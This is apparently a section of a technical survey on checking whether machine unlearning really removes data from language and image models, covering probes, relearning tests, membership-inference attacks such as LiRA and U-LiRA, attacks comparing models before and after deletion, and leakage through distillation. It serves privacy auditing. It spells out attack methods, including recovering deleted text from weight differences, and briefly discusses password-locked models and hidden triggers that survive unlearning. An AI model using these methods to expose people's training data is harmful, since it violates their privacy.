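A probe may learn the removed information from its own training data. A generative probe for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model has about 131 million weights, more than the whole model of English and Korean. Testing the probe on new questions keeps it from scoring well by repeating memorized answers, but only if those questions are independent of the ones it trained on. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so unless Reisizadeh and colleagues put all the questions about an author in either the training set or the test set, the probes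 could have learned facts about the authors they were later tested on.

A probe can also succeed by using general features. A simple probe could probably tell Korean text from English text in the English-only model, since the two languages use different characters. Its success would not show whether the model had ever learned Korean.

This effect can be large in image classifiers. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers without one class and then trained linear probes to distinguish that class from the others. The probes were right 72 to 83 percent of the time on five image collections and more than 97 percent of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The features the models had learned for other classes were enough to set the missing class apart.

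A surviving trace should therefore show up as a difference from the retrained model. On chest X-rays, a method called Boundary Unlearning reduced a classifier's own accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a probe of its hidden representations was 94.7 percent accurate. A probe of a retrained model was 79.2 percent accurate, so only the difference of 15.5 percentage points is evidence of a trace.

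Another method damaged the hidden representations in general. It lowered the probe's accuracy to 69.9 percent, below the level for the retrained model, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes to 34.3 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for the retrained model.

The reasoning applies to every test in this section. A high score can come from general features, from whatever the test itself teaches, or from a surviving trace. A retrained model has similar general features, and the test teaches it the same things, but it has no trace of the forget data. The useful quantity is therefore

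excess = score of the unlearned model − score of the retrained model

Researchers should use the same data, layers and settings for both models, and retrain with several random seeds to find the normal range of scores. Only a score outside that range, on the side that indicates knowledge, suggests that traces survived.

The control model must lack only what the request asked to remove. If an auditor tested for traces of the letters using the English-only model as the control, any model that could read Korean would seem to have kept some.

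Some comparisons are possible without a retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo ranked 150 unlearned models using only the drop that each one's representations caused in the reference model. This ranking had a correlation of 0.994 with the one that used a retrained model. A developer could therefore tell which of two methods was better, but not whether either had removed enough.

### Traces that tests can miss

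A test that works for a whole class can fail for individual records. When Yu and colleagues removed randomly chosen examples instead of a class, their probes were right only about half the time for every method, including simple fine-tuning, which had left clear traces of whole classes. Training on a single image apparently doesn't create a difference that a linear probe can detect, so a negative result from such a probe should do little to reassure the letter writer.

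Fine-tuning tests could miss information that a model outputs only under a particular condition. For example, a model might seem to have lost a set of facts but output them correctly whenever the prompt contains a password. If training it on four fifths of the facts didn't bring back the rest, Deeb and Roger's test would suggest that the remaining facts were gone, yet anyone with the password could still obtain them. Someone without it might fail to extract them even with full access to the weights.

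Even if a developer used the same technique without a password, the facts might still be in the weights, with no known way to reach them.

If a defence stopped fine-tuning from working, a failure to recover a fact would be much harder to interpret, because the model might still hold the fact. This possibility is largely hypothetical, because researchers have broken many such defences by changing the learning rate or the set of weights they train. As long as these attacks work, failing to recover a fact after many varied attempts is fairly good evidence that the fact is gone.

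A fresh student would probably lose information that depended on a password, because the teacher's predictions on ordinary text might never reveal it. But students that match a teacher's probabilities can inherit other hidden triggers.

Fast relearning could also exaggerate how much knowledge survives. Removing all knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, might leave such a distinctive gap that the model could fill in the rest from a few facts. Deeb and Roger largely avoid this problem by using independent facts, which can't be inferred from one another. Even if unlearning had replaced every true statement with its opposite, and a few corrections taught the model to reverse them all, the original information would have been there throughout. The concern is more convincing for a language or another skill whose parts are connected.

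In the table, a positive result means that the unlearned model differs from a suitable retrained model on the same test in a way that suggests latent traces have survived.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed | Earlier training still makes the removed material easier to learn. | The attacks tried found no shortcut, but information may remain under an untested condition. |
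| Generative probe | The layer contains more of the removed answers than general features can explain. | This kind of probe found nothing extra in the layers tested. |
| Linear probe for a class | The hidden representations separate the forgotten class more clearly than retraining would. | No extra linear separation remains, but individual records may still leave traces. |
| Activation patching | The reference model can still use the unlearned model's representations to produce the answer. | The reference model can't use them, because of erasure, damage or a different arrangement of features. |
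| Restoration | Knowledge survives outside the restored part. | Restoring that part isn't enough to bring the knowledge back. |
| REMIND | The loss around the text has a recognisable pattern, though the content may be gone. | The classifier found no such pattern in the variants tested. |
| Activation fragmentation | The model represents the subject more coherently than a model that never learned it. | Coherence is normal for a model without the knowledge, but some attacks may still work. |

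## How is membership leakage measured after unlearning?

The letter writer's concern is that someone with a copy of a letter could tell that the developer once trained on it. To estimate this risk, researchers use unlearning to remove some texts from a model, try to tell them apart from texts the model never saw, and record how often they succeed. If they fail, the attack may have been weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that weak attacks have made many unlearning methods look more private than they are.

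### The likelihood-ratio attack

Loss alone does not reliably indicate membership because some texts are easier to predict than others. A short thank-you note in Korean might have a loss of 2.5 in any model that can process Korean. A letter full of unusual names might have a loss of 3.4 in a model that never saw it and 3.2 in one that did. An attacker who treated every text with a loss below 3 as a training text would wrongly flag many thank-you notes and miss the letter even when the model had trained on it.

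Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which sets a separate standard for each text. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models. Some train on the letter and some don't. The attacker scores the letter with every shadow model and fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that didn't. Then the attacker scores the letter with the real target and computes

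Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here s is the target's score, and N gives the height of each fitted curve at s. The curves have means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.

If the shadow models' losses average 3.2 with the letter and 3.4 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a target loss of 3.2 gives a ratio of about 7.4. That loss is 7.4 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. A loss of 3.3 gives a ratio of 1, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

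The attacker guesses "member" when the ratio exceeds a threshold set high enough to keep false alarms rare. For classifiers, the score is usually log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because this quantity is roughly normally distributed.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation and uses only shadow models that never trained on the letter. The attacker checks how unusual the target's score would be among the scores of those models. In the example, only about 2 percent of such models would have a loss of 3.2 or less. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) reports that LiRA is still the main benchmark for attacks that use shadow models.

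### Adapting the attack to unlearning

LiRA compares texts that a model trained on with texts it didn't, but a letter removed by unlearning belongs to neither group. Gradient ascent might raise the model's loss on the letter to about 6. An attacker using LiRA would treat that loss as overwhelming evidence that the letter was never in the training data, even though a model that had never seen the letter would not have such a high loss on it.

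In Hayes and colleagues' version, U-LiRA, the attacker trains one group of shadow models on the letter and then unlearns it with the developer's method, while the other group never trains on it. If the unlearned group's losses average 6 and the untouched group's average 3.4, a loss of 6 on the target model is now clear evidence that the letter was trained on and then removed. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two groups would have the same distribution of scores and the attacker could only guess.

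RULI, an attack that Naderloui and colleagues presented in 2025, also compares examples the model was trained on and then unlearned with examples it never saw in training. For each example, it measures how exposed the example is to an attacker and how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one.

Both attacks require tens of training runs to estimate the distributions. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* by training two models on complementary halves of the data and merging them, so a single run provides scores both with and without each example.

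### Why averages can hide exposed people

The usual summary of an attack is its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen removed text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unseen one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

An attack that tries to tell 1,000 removed letters from 1,000 unseen ones might identify ten of the removed letters with certainty and only guess about the other 990. Its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, close to chance, even though it completely exposes ten letters.

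Measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate reveals the ten exposed letters. The attacker sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of unseen letters, which here is one letter. The attack then catches the ten exposed letters and about one other, or 1.1 percent of the removed letters, which is 11 times the rate expected from guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

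Exposure varies a great deal from one example to another. Hayes and colleagues tested an image classifier and PaLM 2, a Google language model, and found that attacks tailored to each example were much stronger than attacks that used one rule for all. Several unlearning methods made some removed examples harder to detect and others easier. Models unlearn examples at different speeds, so a stopping point that suits one example can be too early or too late for another. A simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each example didn't help. The order of the training batches also affected which examples were exposed.

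Unusual records may be at particular risk. Wei and colleagues took Enron emails that contained phone numbers and changed only the area codes, using 484, which occurs once in the collection, whereas Houston's 713 occurs 135,307 times. After unlearning, leakage was at least 20 percent higher for the altered records in most of the settings they tried, which covered six unlearning methods and two other datasets with different kinds of personal information. A benchmark that picks its forget set at random will rarely include such records.

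Xiao, Jin and colleagues measure the problem for each example directly. For a removed letter, they compare the distribution of scores over many unlearned models, P, with the distribution over many retrained models, Q:

non-overlap = 1 − ∫ min(P(s), Q(s)) ds

The non-overlap between the two curves is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't touch. For two normal curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.68. Leading unlearning methods came close to retraining in average accuracy but still had a large non-overlap for individual examples. Adding a loss term that steers each example towards its own target distribution reduced the non-overlap by up to 87 percent.

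### Why a score below chance also leaks

An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as an AUC of 0.9, because the attacker can simply reverse the guesses. Scores this low typically appear when unlearning goes too far and gives removed letters higher losses than letters the model never saw. An attacker can then pick out the letters someone asked to remove.

The MUSE benchmark therefore compares the unlearned model's AUC with a retrained model's. Wei and colleagues give the formula for its PrivLeak score as

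PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Both AUCs measure how well an attack separates the forget set from unseen test data. PrivLeak should be near zero. If the retrained model scores 0.50 and the unlearned model 0.65, PrivLeak is 0.30, and the positive sign means the unlearned model has forgotten too little. If the unlearned model scores 0.10 instead, PrivLeak is −0.80, which means it has forgotten too much.

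PrivLeak normally relies on simple attacks that need no shadow models. One uses the loss, another divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, and a third, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. PrivLeak averages over the forget set, so it can miss the ten exposed letters in the earlier example.

### Choosing texts for comparison

A membership attack doesn't always score 0.5, or chance, on a retrained model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of those records. An attack on the retrained models should do no better than chance at detecting the 200 records, since they weren't used in that fine-tuning. Gulati and Wunder scored each record by dividing its loss after fine-tuning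 by its loss before.

| Benchmark | Llama, AUC after exact retraining | Qwen, AUC after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

The result was close to chance on ArxivMIA, a collection of paper abstracts, but on BookMIA the same test would have rejected a deletion that was correct by definition.

The comparison texts were the likely cause. BookMIA's "members" are book passages that a base model probably saw in pretraining, and its "non-members" come from a different group of books. Gulati and Wunder drew both the forget set and the retain set from the members. Training on 800 member passages probably also improved the model's predictions on the 200 removed passages, but improved them less on the non-members. The attack could then separate the two groups of books without detecting whether the 200 passages had been removed.

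To test this explanation, they replaced the non-members with 300 passages that came from the same group as the removed ones but weren't used in fine-tuning. Qwen's AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this check after seeing the first result and didn't repeat it with Llama, so it supports the explanation only for Qwen. Before fine-tuning, the original models' AUC was about 0.46 on both benchmarks, which gave no sign of the problem.

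PrivLeak only partly solves this problem. It subtracts the retrained model's score, then divides the difference by that same score, so a given rise counts for more when the baseline is low. A rise of 0.122 gives a PrivLeak of 0.24 if the retrained model scores 0.5, but 1 if it scores 0.122. Using better comparison texts is safer than correcting the score afterwards.

An AUC near 0.5 can also come from damage to the model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Four gave an average AUC close to chance on ArxivMIA, but all four ruined the model, multiplying its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on retained text by between 13 and 49 million. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the loss on the forget set to move at least half as far as under retraining, the loss on the retain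 set to stay nearly fixed, and perplexity to rise by no more than 10 percent. None of the approximate methods they tested on ArxivMIA met every requirement.

### Texts that a model can't guess

Poorly chosen texts can also make an attack look too weak. A language model predicts ordinary unseen text well because such text resembles its training text, so the texts to be removed may be hard to tell apart from unseen texts even before unlearning. An auditor would then credit the unlearning method with privacy that was already there.

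*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by adding texts with wrong labels. For example, the film review "I love this movie so much!" might be labelled "negative". A model is unlikely to predict that label unless it trained on that example.

The U-LiRA+ attack measures membership leakage by applying U-LiRA to mislabelled examples. One test of it used two collections of comments written by GPT-4-based agents, which the models couldn't have seen in pretraining. Two language models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b, had all their weights fine-tuned to classify each commenter as young or old, or as having a high or low income. Unlearning then removed about 1 percent of the training examples.

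Du and colleagues report that the attack still identified over 70 percent of unlearned texts at an error rate below 0.1 percent. The share identified depended heavily on the setting. For gradient ascent on OPT-1.3b with the age data, unlearning appeared to cut the true-positive rate from 21.0 to 1.6 percent when measured with ordinary U-LiRA. When measured with mislabelled texts, the true-positive rate was still 17.2 percent after unlearning. Exact retraining did remove the texts.

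These deliberately worst-case results show that the methods can leave clear evidence of a record, but not that an ordinary letter would be equally exposed. The models also learned to assign one of two labels, so a wrong answer is much easier to define than it would be for a letter in a language model's pretraining data.

### Large pretrained models and the choice of attack

Attacks on pretraining data have generally been much less successful. In one small example, Gulati and Wunder's check before fine-tuning separated likely pretraining texts from others with an AUC of 0.46. Reversing the guesses would raise that to 0.54, only slightly better than chance. Du and colleagues chose classification partly because membership inference for generated text still lacks robust measures.

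Overfitting probably explains much of the difference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Pretraining often uses a text only once or a few times among billions of others, so this ratio tends to be close to 1. Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer records and may repeat each one several times, as in Gulati and Wunder, who used six passes.

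This is some comfort for the letter writer, whose letters were a tiny part of a billion Korean tokens, but a low average doesn't rule out a few exposed letters. The strongest attacks are also rarely affordable at this scale, since LiRA would require pretraining many large models. Most evidence of weak leakage from large models therefore comes from weak attacks and doesn't show how much a well-funded attacker could learn.

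The choice of attack can also change which unlearning method looks best. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared SalUn and SFR-on on image classifiers. Each attack was trained on a retrained model and applied to both unlearned models, to measure how much its accuracy changed. Under the strongest attacks, SFR-on was generally closer to retraining when the forget set was a single category, or 5 or 10 percent of the data, and SalUn was closer when it was half the data. Other attacks gave gaps of different sizes and sometimes reversed the order. A developer could therefore pick an attack that favours their own method, even unintentionally.

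### Comparing the models before and after deletion

So far the attacker has had only the unlearned model, but many people could also have the earlier model, or at least a record of its answers. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep it after the developer withdraws it, and a customer can save a commercial model's outputs before an update.

A simple average shows how comparing results from before and after a removal can expose what was removed. Suppose the average age of 100 people is 40. One person withdraws, and the average age of the remaining 99 is 39.6. The new average is exactly what it would have been if that person had never been included, and no one can learn anything about the person from it alone. But anyone who knows both averages can work out that the person was about 80.

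In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect on classifiers. Their attack model used the probabilities that the original and unlearned models gave for a record, or the difference between them, to predict whether the developer had deleted that record. On a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary attack on the original model had an AUC near 0.5, while the attack with both models reached 0.89, so deletion exposed someone whom the original model hardly exposed. Publishing only the predicted label, smoothing the probabilities or training with differential privacy stopped the attack, but publishing only the top probability didn't.

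Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, separated this risk from any failure of unlearning by using models that allow exact deletion. These models turn each image into a list of numbers φ with a fixed procedure and fit only a final layer W by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

Here G and B are the sums of φφᵀ and φyᵀ over all the images, y encodes each image's label, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its terms from both sums and solves the equation again. The team extended the method to models that also select λ and label some of their own training data. For all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error.

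The privacy test used 256 small, deliberately overfitted models, with a random tenth of each model's data deleted. U-LiRA did no better than chance when it had only the model from after deletion. With the models from both before and after, its AUC was 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion. A single deletion is easier to detect because the whole difference between the models comes from one record, while in a batch the effects mix. On other datasets and feature types, the AUC for batches was between 0.89 and 0.98.

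The models in this experiment were small, and the researchers chose overfitted ones so that there would be something to leak. None were language models. In a separate study, Du and colleagues tested language models. Using only the losses from before and after deletion, and allowing one mistake, they correctly identified about 28 records on average after retraining, compared with about 5 after gradient ascent. When they used the model's confidence instead, retraining exposed the fewest records. Their conclusion that retraining is more vulnerable therefore depends on which score is used.

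Someone with the model's weights from before and after unlearning may recover the deleted text itself. Du and colleagues started from a random guess at the text and calculated how unlearning that guess would have changed the original weights. They then adjusted the guess until the direction of this change matched the difference between the two models. When the developer had removed one of 1,000 examples by gradient ascent, the attack recovered about 81 percent of the words from Pythia-1.4b and 44 percent from OPT-1.3b.

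These attacks are less reliable when the attacker must search a large collection for a few deleted records. If a fraction π of the candidates are deleted records, the share of flagged records that really were deleted is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where t is the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. With one deleted record for every 100 others, an attack that catches 95 percent of deleted records and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest has a precision of only 49 percent. Gulati and Wunder found that comparing losses before and after exact retraining separated deleted from retained records with an AUC above 0.99. At one deletion per 100 retained records, they projected a precision of 37 to 79 percent for their two best detectors. But someone who wants to know about one particular letter and already has good reason to suspect its removal needs much less evidence.

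### Why output scores can't prove forgetting

Yong and colleagues proved that models with identical outputs can have different hidden representations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, as a result, no score computed from outputs alone can show that the data are gone. This applies to accuracy, the success of a membership attack that queries the model, and distance from a retrained model's outputs. If the original model's features are added to any model that passes such a test, and are connected to the output only through weights of zero, the combined model gets the same score but still holds everything the original had learned.

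This proves that such a model can exist, not that unlearning usually produces one. The researchers' experiments suggest the problem is real. They trained an image classifier on data in which 1 percent of the images carried a hidden trigger that made the model give a chosen wrong label. Editing one layer reduced the trigger's success rate from at least 77 percent to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. When the last layer was edited, a single training step on a batch that included eight trigger images brought the rate back to at least 76 percent. In a model that had never learned the trigger, the rate stayed at 1 to 2 percent after the same step.

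The theorem matters most when attackers can get the weights. If people can only query a model, matching the retrained model's outputs would be enough to stop them from learning anything more about the letter from that model. But such a match is hard to establish, because any real audit covers a limited set of queries.

### Leakage about people whose data remain

Deleting one person's data can also affect the privacy of people who did not request deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that leakage increased for more than half of the retained training examples with two leading unlearning methods. Unlearning often includes extra training on the retain set to preserve performance, which may strengthen the model's memorization of those examples.

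Full retraining may also make the retained data easier to identify. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, applied an older membership attack to image classifiers before and after retraining. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained images that the attack correctly labelled as members rose from 80.3 to 90.9 percent. A model with less training data may overfit what is left. However, these figures cover only members, so the real loss of privacy would be smaller if the attack also labelled more unseen images as members after retraining.

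An attacker with access to both the original and unlearned models can also learn more about retained records. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed 5 percent of CIFAR-10 from an image classifier and found that its predictions barely changed on the remaining training images but changed more on unseen images. The model had memorised the retained images, whereas its performance on unseen ones depended on general patterns that the deletion had weakened. They proved that the unlearned model adds information about membership exactly when the size of this change is distributed differently for members and non-members.

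An attacker could request the deletion of their own data, then compare the models from before and after the deletion to investigate other people. Fu and colleagues built a classifier that uses both models' predictions to sort records into deleted, retained and unseen. On one image collection it was right 95.6 percent of the time, even though the developer had used a form of exact unlearning. Of three defences they tested, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

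The experiments on retained data mostly involved image classifiers and the removal of a sizeable share of the training set. The English and Korean model was trained on about a billion tokens of each language, so deleting a handful of letters would probably change its predictions far less, perhaps by less than the random variation between two training runs. If the developer removed all the Korean text, the predictions would change much more, so the risk to other correspondents would be greater.

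## Does distillation hide the teacher's training data?

A student distilled using only public texts can't leak more about its teacher's training data than the teacher can, but it can still leak a lot. Suppose a company trains a teacher on the letter writer's letters, distils it into a student using only public texts, then deletes the teacher and releases the student. The student might seem unable to reveal anything about the letters because it never trained on them, and several privacy defences rely on this intuition.

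### Why the student can't leak more than the teacher

The limit comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let M be the answer to the question of whether the letters were in the teacher's training data, T the teacher and S the student. If M can affect the student only through the teacher, then

I(M; S) ≤ I(M; T)

where I is mutual information. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the teacher could distil a student from it and attack that student, so no attack on the student can beat the best attack on the teacher.

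Suppose an attacker can get a clue from the teacher about whether it trained on a particular letter, and the clue is correct 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that distillation preserves the clue 80 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. An attacker with only the student is right when a correct clue is preserved or a wrong one is reversed, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time. If the letter was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the clue's information about whether it was included falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17. The theorem doesn't guarantee any loss, however, because a student that preserved the clue perfectly would leak as much as its teacher.

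The inequality also requires that the distillation texts exclude the letters, a condition developers can easily break. If the texts include the letters, the student is trained on them directly, and the teacher no longer limits what the student can leak.

### Attacks on distilled students

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, carried out the first systematic test of how much membership information passes from teacher to student. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records, and gave the teacher and student separate parts of each collection. For CIFAR-10, they removed 5,275 duplicates, then trained teachers on images from a pool of 30,000 and students on images from another 14,725.

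Their two main attacks adapt LiRA, which compares a model's score for an example with the scores of shadow models trained with and without it. In Transfer LiRA, the shadow models are teachers, and the attacker compares the student with them directly. This works if the student behaves enough like its teacher. In End-to-End LiRA, the attacker also distils a student from each shadow teacher and compares the real student with these students. This accounts for the information lost in distillation, but the attacker needs the student's training data.

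Distillation reduced the attacks' average success but made little difference for some examples. Under End-to-End LiRA, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, less than 5 points for 5 percent of the shopping records, and less than 4 points for 5 percent of the hospital records. Some of these examples had been easy to detect in the teacher, so low initial accuracy doesn't explain all the small drops. Jagielski and colleagues say that a "large fraction" of examples gained almost no protection. That is a stronger claim than these percentages support, although 5 percent of a large collection can still be many people.

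### How one photograph can leak through others

Since the students never trained on the teacher's examples, the leaked information must have passed through the teacher's answers about other examples. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with an attack that used only those answers.

One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". The researchers trained thousands of shadow models, some with the parrot and some without, and looked for images in the student's data that the two groups scored differently for "bird". They kept the ten most informative images and multiplied their likelihood ratios. From the product, they could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only two of the ten images were birds. The others had red colours similar to the parrot's, and training on the parrot had made the teacher more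 likely to confuse them with birds.

Weak clues can combine into stronger evidence. If each of ten independent answers is 1.2 times as likely when the parrot was in the training data as when it wasn't, all ten together are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely.

This attack requires too many resources to be a practical threat, and it caught only about 0.1 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. It is useful because it explains the leak. Attacking the student worked better than attacking the teacher's answers, even though the student was trained on those answers. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies to the best possible attack. Training on the answers may have combined scattered clues into a form that is easier to detect.

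Something similar could happen with text. Training on a letter with an unusual phrase might slightly change the teacher's predictions for public texts with similar phrases, and the student would learn those predictions. The researchers didn't run this attack on text because of the cost.

Duplicates of the teacher's examples in the student's data increased the leakage, but using very different data didn't reduce it. When a CIFAR-10 teacher labelled images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, its student leaked more than one distilled on CIFAR-10 images. The teacher's predictions were less certain on the unfamiliar images and spread probability over more classes, so the labels could carry more traces of its training data.

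### Six ways to distil a language model

The language model in that study was very small. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested larger models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families. Their teachers had 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and their students had 124 million to 3 billion. The data were instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The teacher and student trained on separate sets of 5,500 records, with little wording in common.

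The researchers compared six distillation methods and ran seven attacks on each student. The table gives the results of one attack on the largest OPT student, which has 1.3 billion weights. The attack compares the student's loss on a record with the loss of the teacher model before it was fine-tuned. The last column is the share of the teacher's training records that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so guessing would score 1 percent.

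| Model | Distillation text | AUC | Records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None | 0.98 | 64% |
| ImitKD student | Written by the student | 0.83 | 2.7% |
| SeqKD student | Written by the teacher | 0.77 | 9.0% |
| KD student | Public | 0.76 | 1.9% |
| DistiLLM student | Public and student-written | 0.72 | 1.3% |
| MiniLLM student | Public and student-written | 0.66 | 1.3% |
| GKD student | Public | 0.64 | 0.9% |

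Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods protects the teacher's data, but the table shows that every method removed most of the leakage at the strict threshold, where false alarms must be rare. ImitKD has the highest AUC, but SeqKD exposes more than three times as many records at that threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher sometimes repeats private records in the text it generates, and that the SeqKD student then trains on them directly.

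The AUC range from 0.64 to 0.83 also does not hold for every attack or model. With the plain loss attack, the same OPT students scored between 0.55 and 0.64. The LLaMA-2 students scored between 0.50 and 0.58 across the attacks reported for them, so some leaked almost nothing that these attacks could detect. Yet the strongest attack on the LLaMA-2 student distilled with SeqKD, with an AUC of only 0.58, identified 6.4 percent of member records at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. None of the seven attacks used shadow models, so stronger attacks might detect more leakage.

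Leakage also depended on the loss function. Of the four compared, forward KL divergence, which Lee and colleagues used in Unlearn-and-Distill, leaked the most, and reverse KL leaked the least. Reverse KL weights the differences by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, so it penalises a student less for giving low probability to tokens that are likely only under the teacher. This may be why it leaked less. Smaller students also leaked less, but they performed worse.

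### Membership and memorisation can disagree

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many tokens of a private record the teacher and student could each reproduce, up to 32. For 11.35 percent of the records tested, the student reproduced exactly as many as the teacher.

The records most exposed to membership inference differed from those that students reproduced best. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs close to 0.9. They worked worst on classification, summarisation and closed questions, which come with a passage containing the answer. AUCs for these were below 0.6, even though classification and closed questions had the most verbatim memorisation.

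The type of answer may explain this. The answer to a closed question is often a short phrase from the passage, so a good model can produce it word for word whether or not the teacher trained on that record. A poem could be worded in many ways, so a student is unlikely to reproduce one exactly, but if the student gives its exact words a slightly raised probability, that is good evidence that the teacher trained on it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

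### Students that companies have released

In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) compared 12 pairs of existing teacher and student models, including BERT with DistilBERT and Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 3B. Using three simple attacks, they found no consistent difference in overall accuracy between teachers and students. Of the ten statistically significant differences, seven favoured the teacher. They also report that students expose members more, while teachers expose non-members more.

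This last finding is weaker than it sounds. In the Llama pair, the attack was right about 16.3 percent of the texts only when it used the student, and all of these were members. It was right about another 14.4 percent only when it used the teacher, and all of these were non-members. So the attack labelled all of these texts "member" with the student and "non-member" with the teacher. Using the student instead of the teacher therefore raised the true-positive rate by about 33 percentage points and the false-positive rate by about 29. The researchers used the same threshold for both models, chosen at random within limits, so a general difference in the models' losses could produce this pattern even if neither model leaked more.

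The study also treats a teacher's training data as the student's. Released students may have trained on some of the same texts directly, in which case the data processing inequality wouldn't apply to them. The results are therefore poor evidence of what distillation itself passes on.

### Students rarely recite the teacher's texts

Distillation looks much safer when the test is verbatim memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts. They then trained two models with 1.4 billion weights each on the same texts: a student that matched the teacher's probabilities, and an ordinary model fine-tuned to predict the actual next token. A text counted as memorised if a model, given the text's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

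The teacher had memorised 0.33 percent of the texts, the ordinary model 0.17 percent and the student 0.07 percent. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary model, so general weakness doesn't explain its lower memorisation rate. The order was the same with two other model families.

To find out what the student had inherited, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model hadn't. The student had memorised only 18 of them. Both other models had also memorised nearly all the texts that the student memorised overall. These tended to be repetitive and compress well.

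The researchers attribute the difference to the training target. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the actual next token all the probability, even in a text that the model is too small to predict well. In distillation, a student that can't match the teacher's confidence can make a less certain prediction instead. The student had memorised 706 texts. When the researchers removed these from its training data and distilled again from the same teacher, the number of memorised texts fell to four. This suggests that a student seldom recites a text it hasn't trained on, even if its teacher can recite it.

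### Hard distillation carries more risk

The discussion above concerns soft distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. In hard distillation, such as SeqKD, the student trains on text the teacher generates. If the teacher reproduces private text, that text enters the student's training data directly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) also points out this risk.

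Borkar and colleagues' hard-distilled and soft-distilled students had the same overall memorisation rate, 0.07 percent. But the hard-distilled student had memorised 50 texts that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model hadn't, while the soft-distilled student had memorised 18. The setup may exaggerate this risk, because the researchers prompted the teacher with the first 50 tokens of its own training texts, which makes it more likely to recite them.

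Hard distillation can produce more memorisation than ordinary training. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations of the sentences in its training data. The students reproduced 3.4 percent more of the original translations than ordinary models of the same size did after training on those translations. The share of reproduced translations that a model could produce from at most three quarters of the source sentence was also 57 percent higher for the students than for the ordinary models. The students still memorised less than their teachers.

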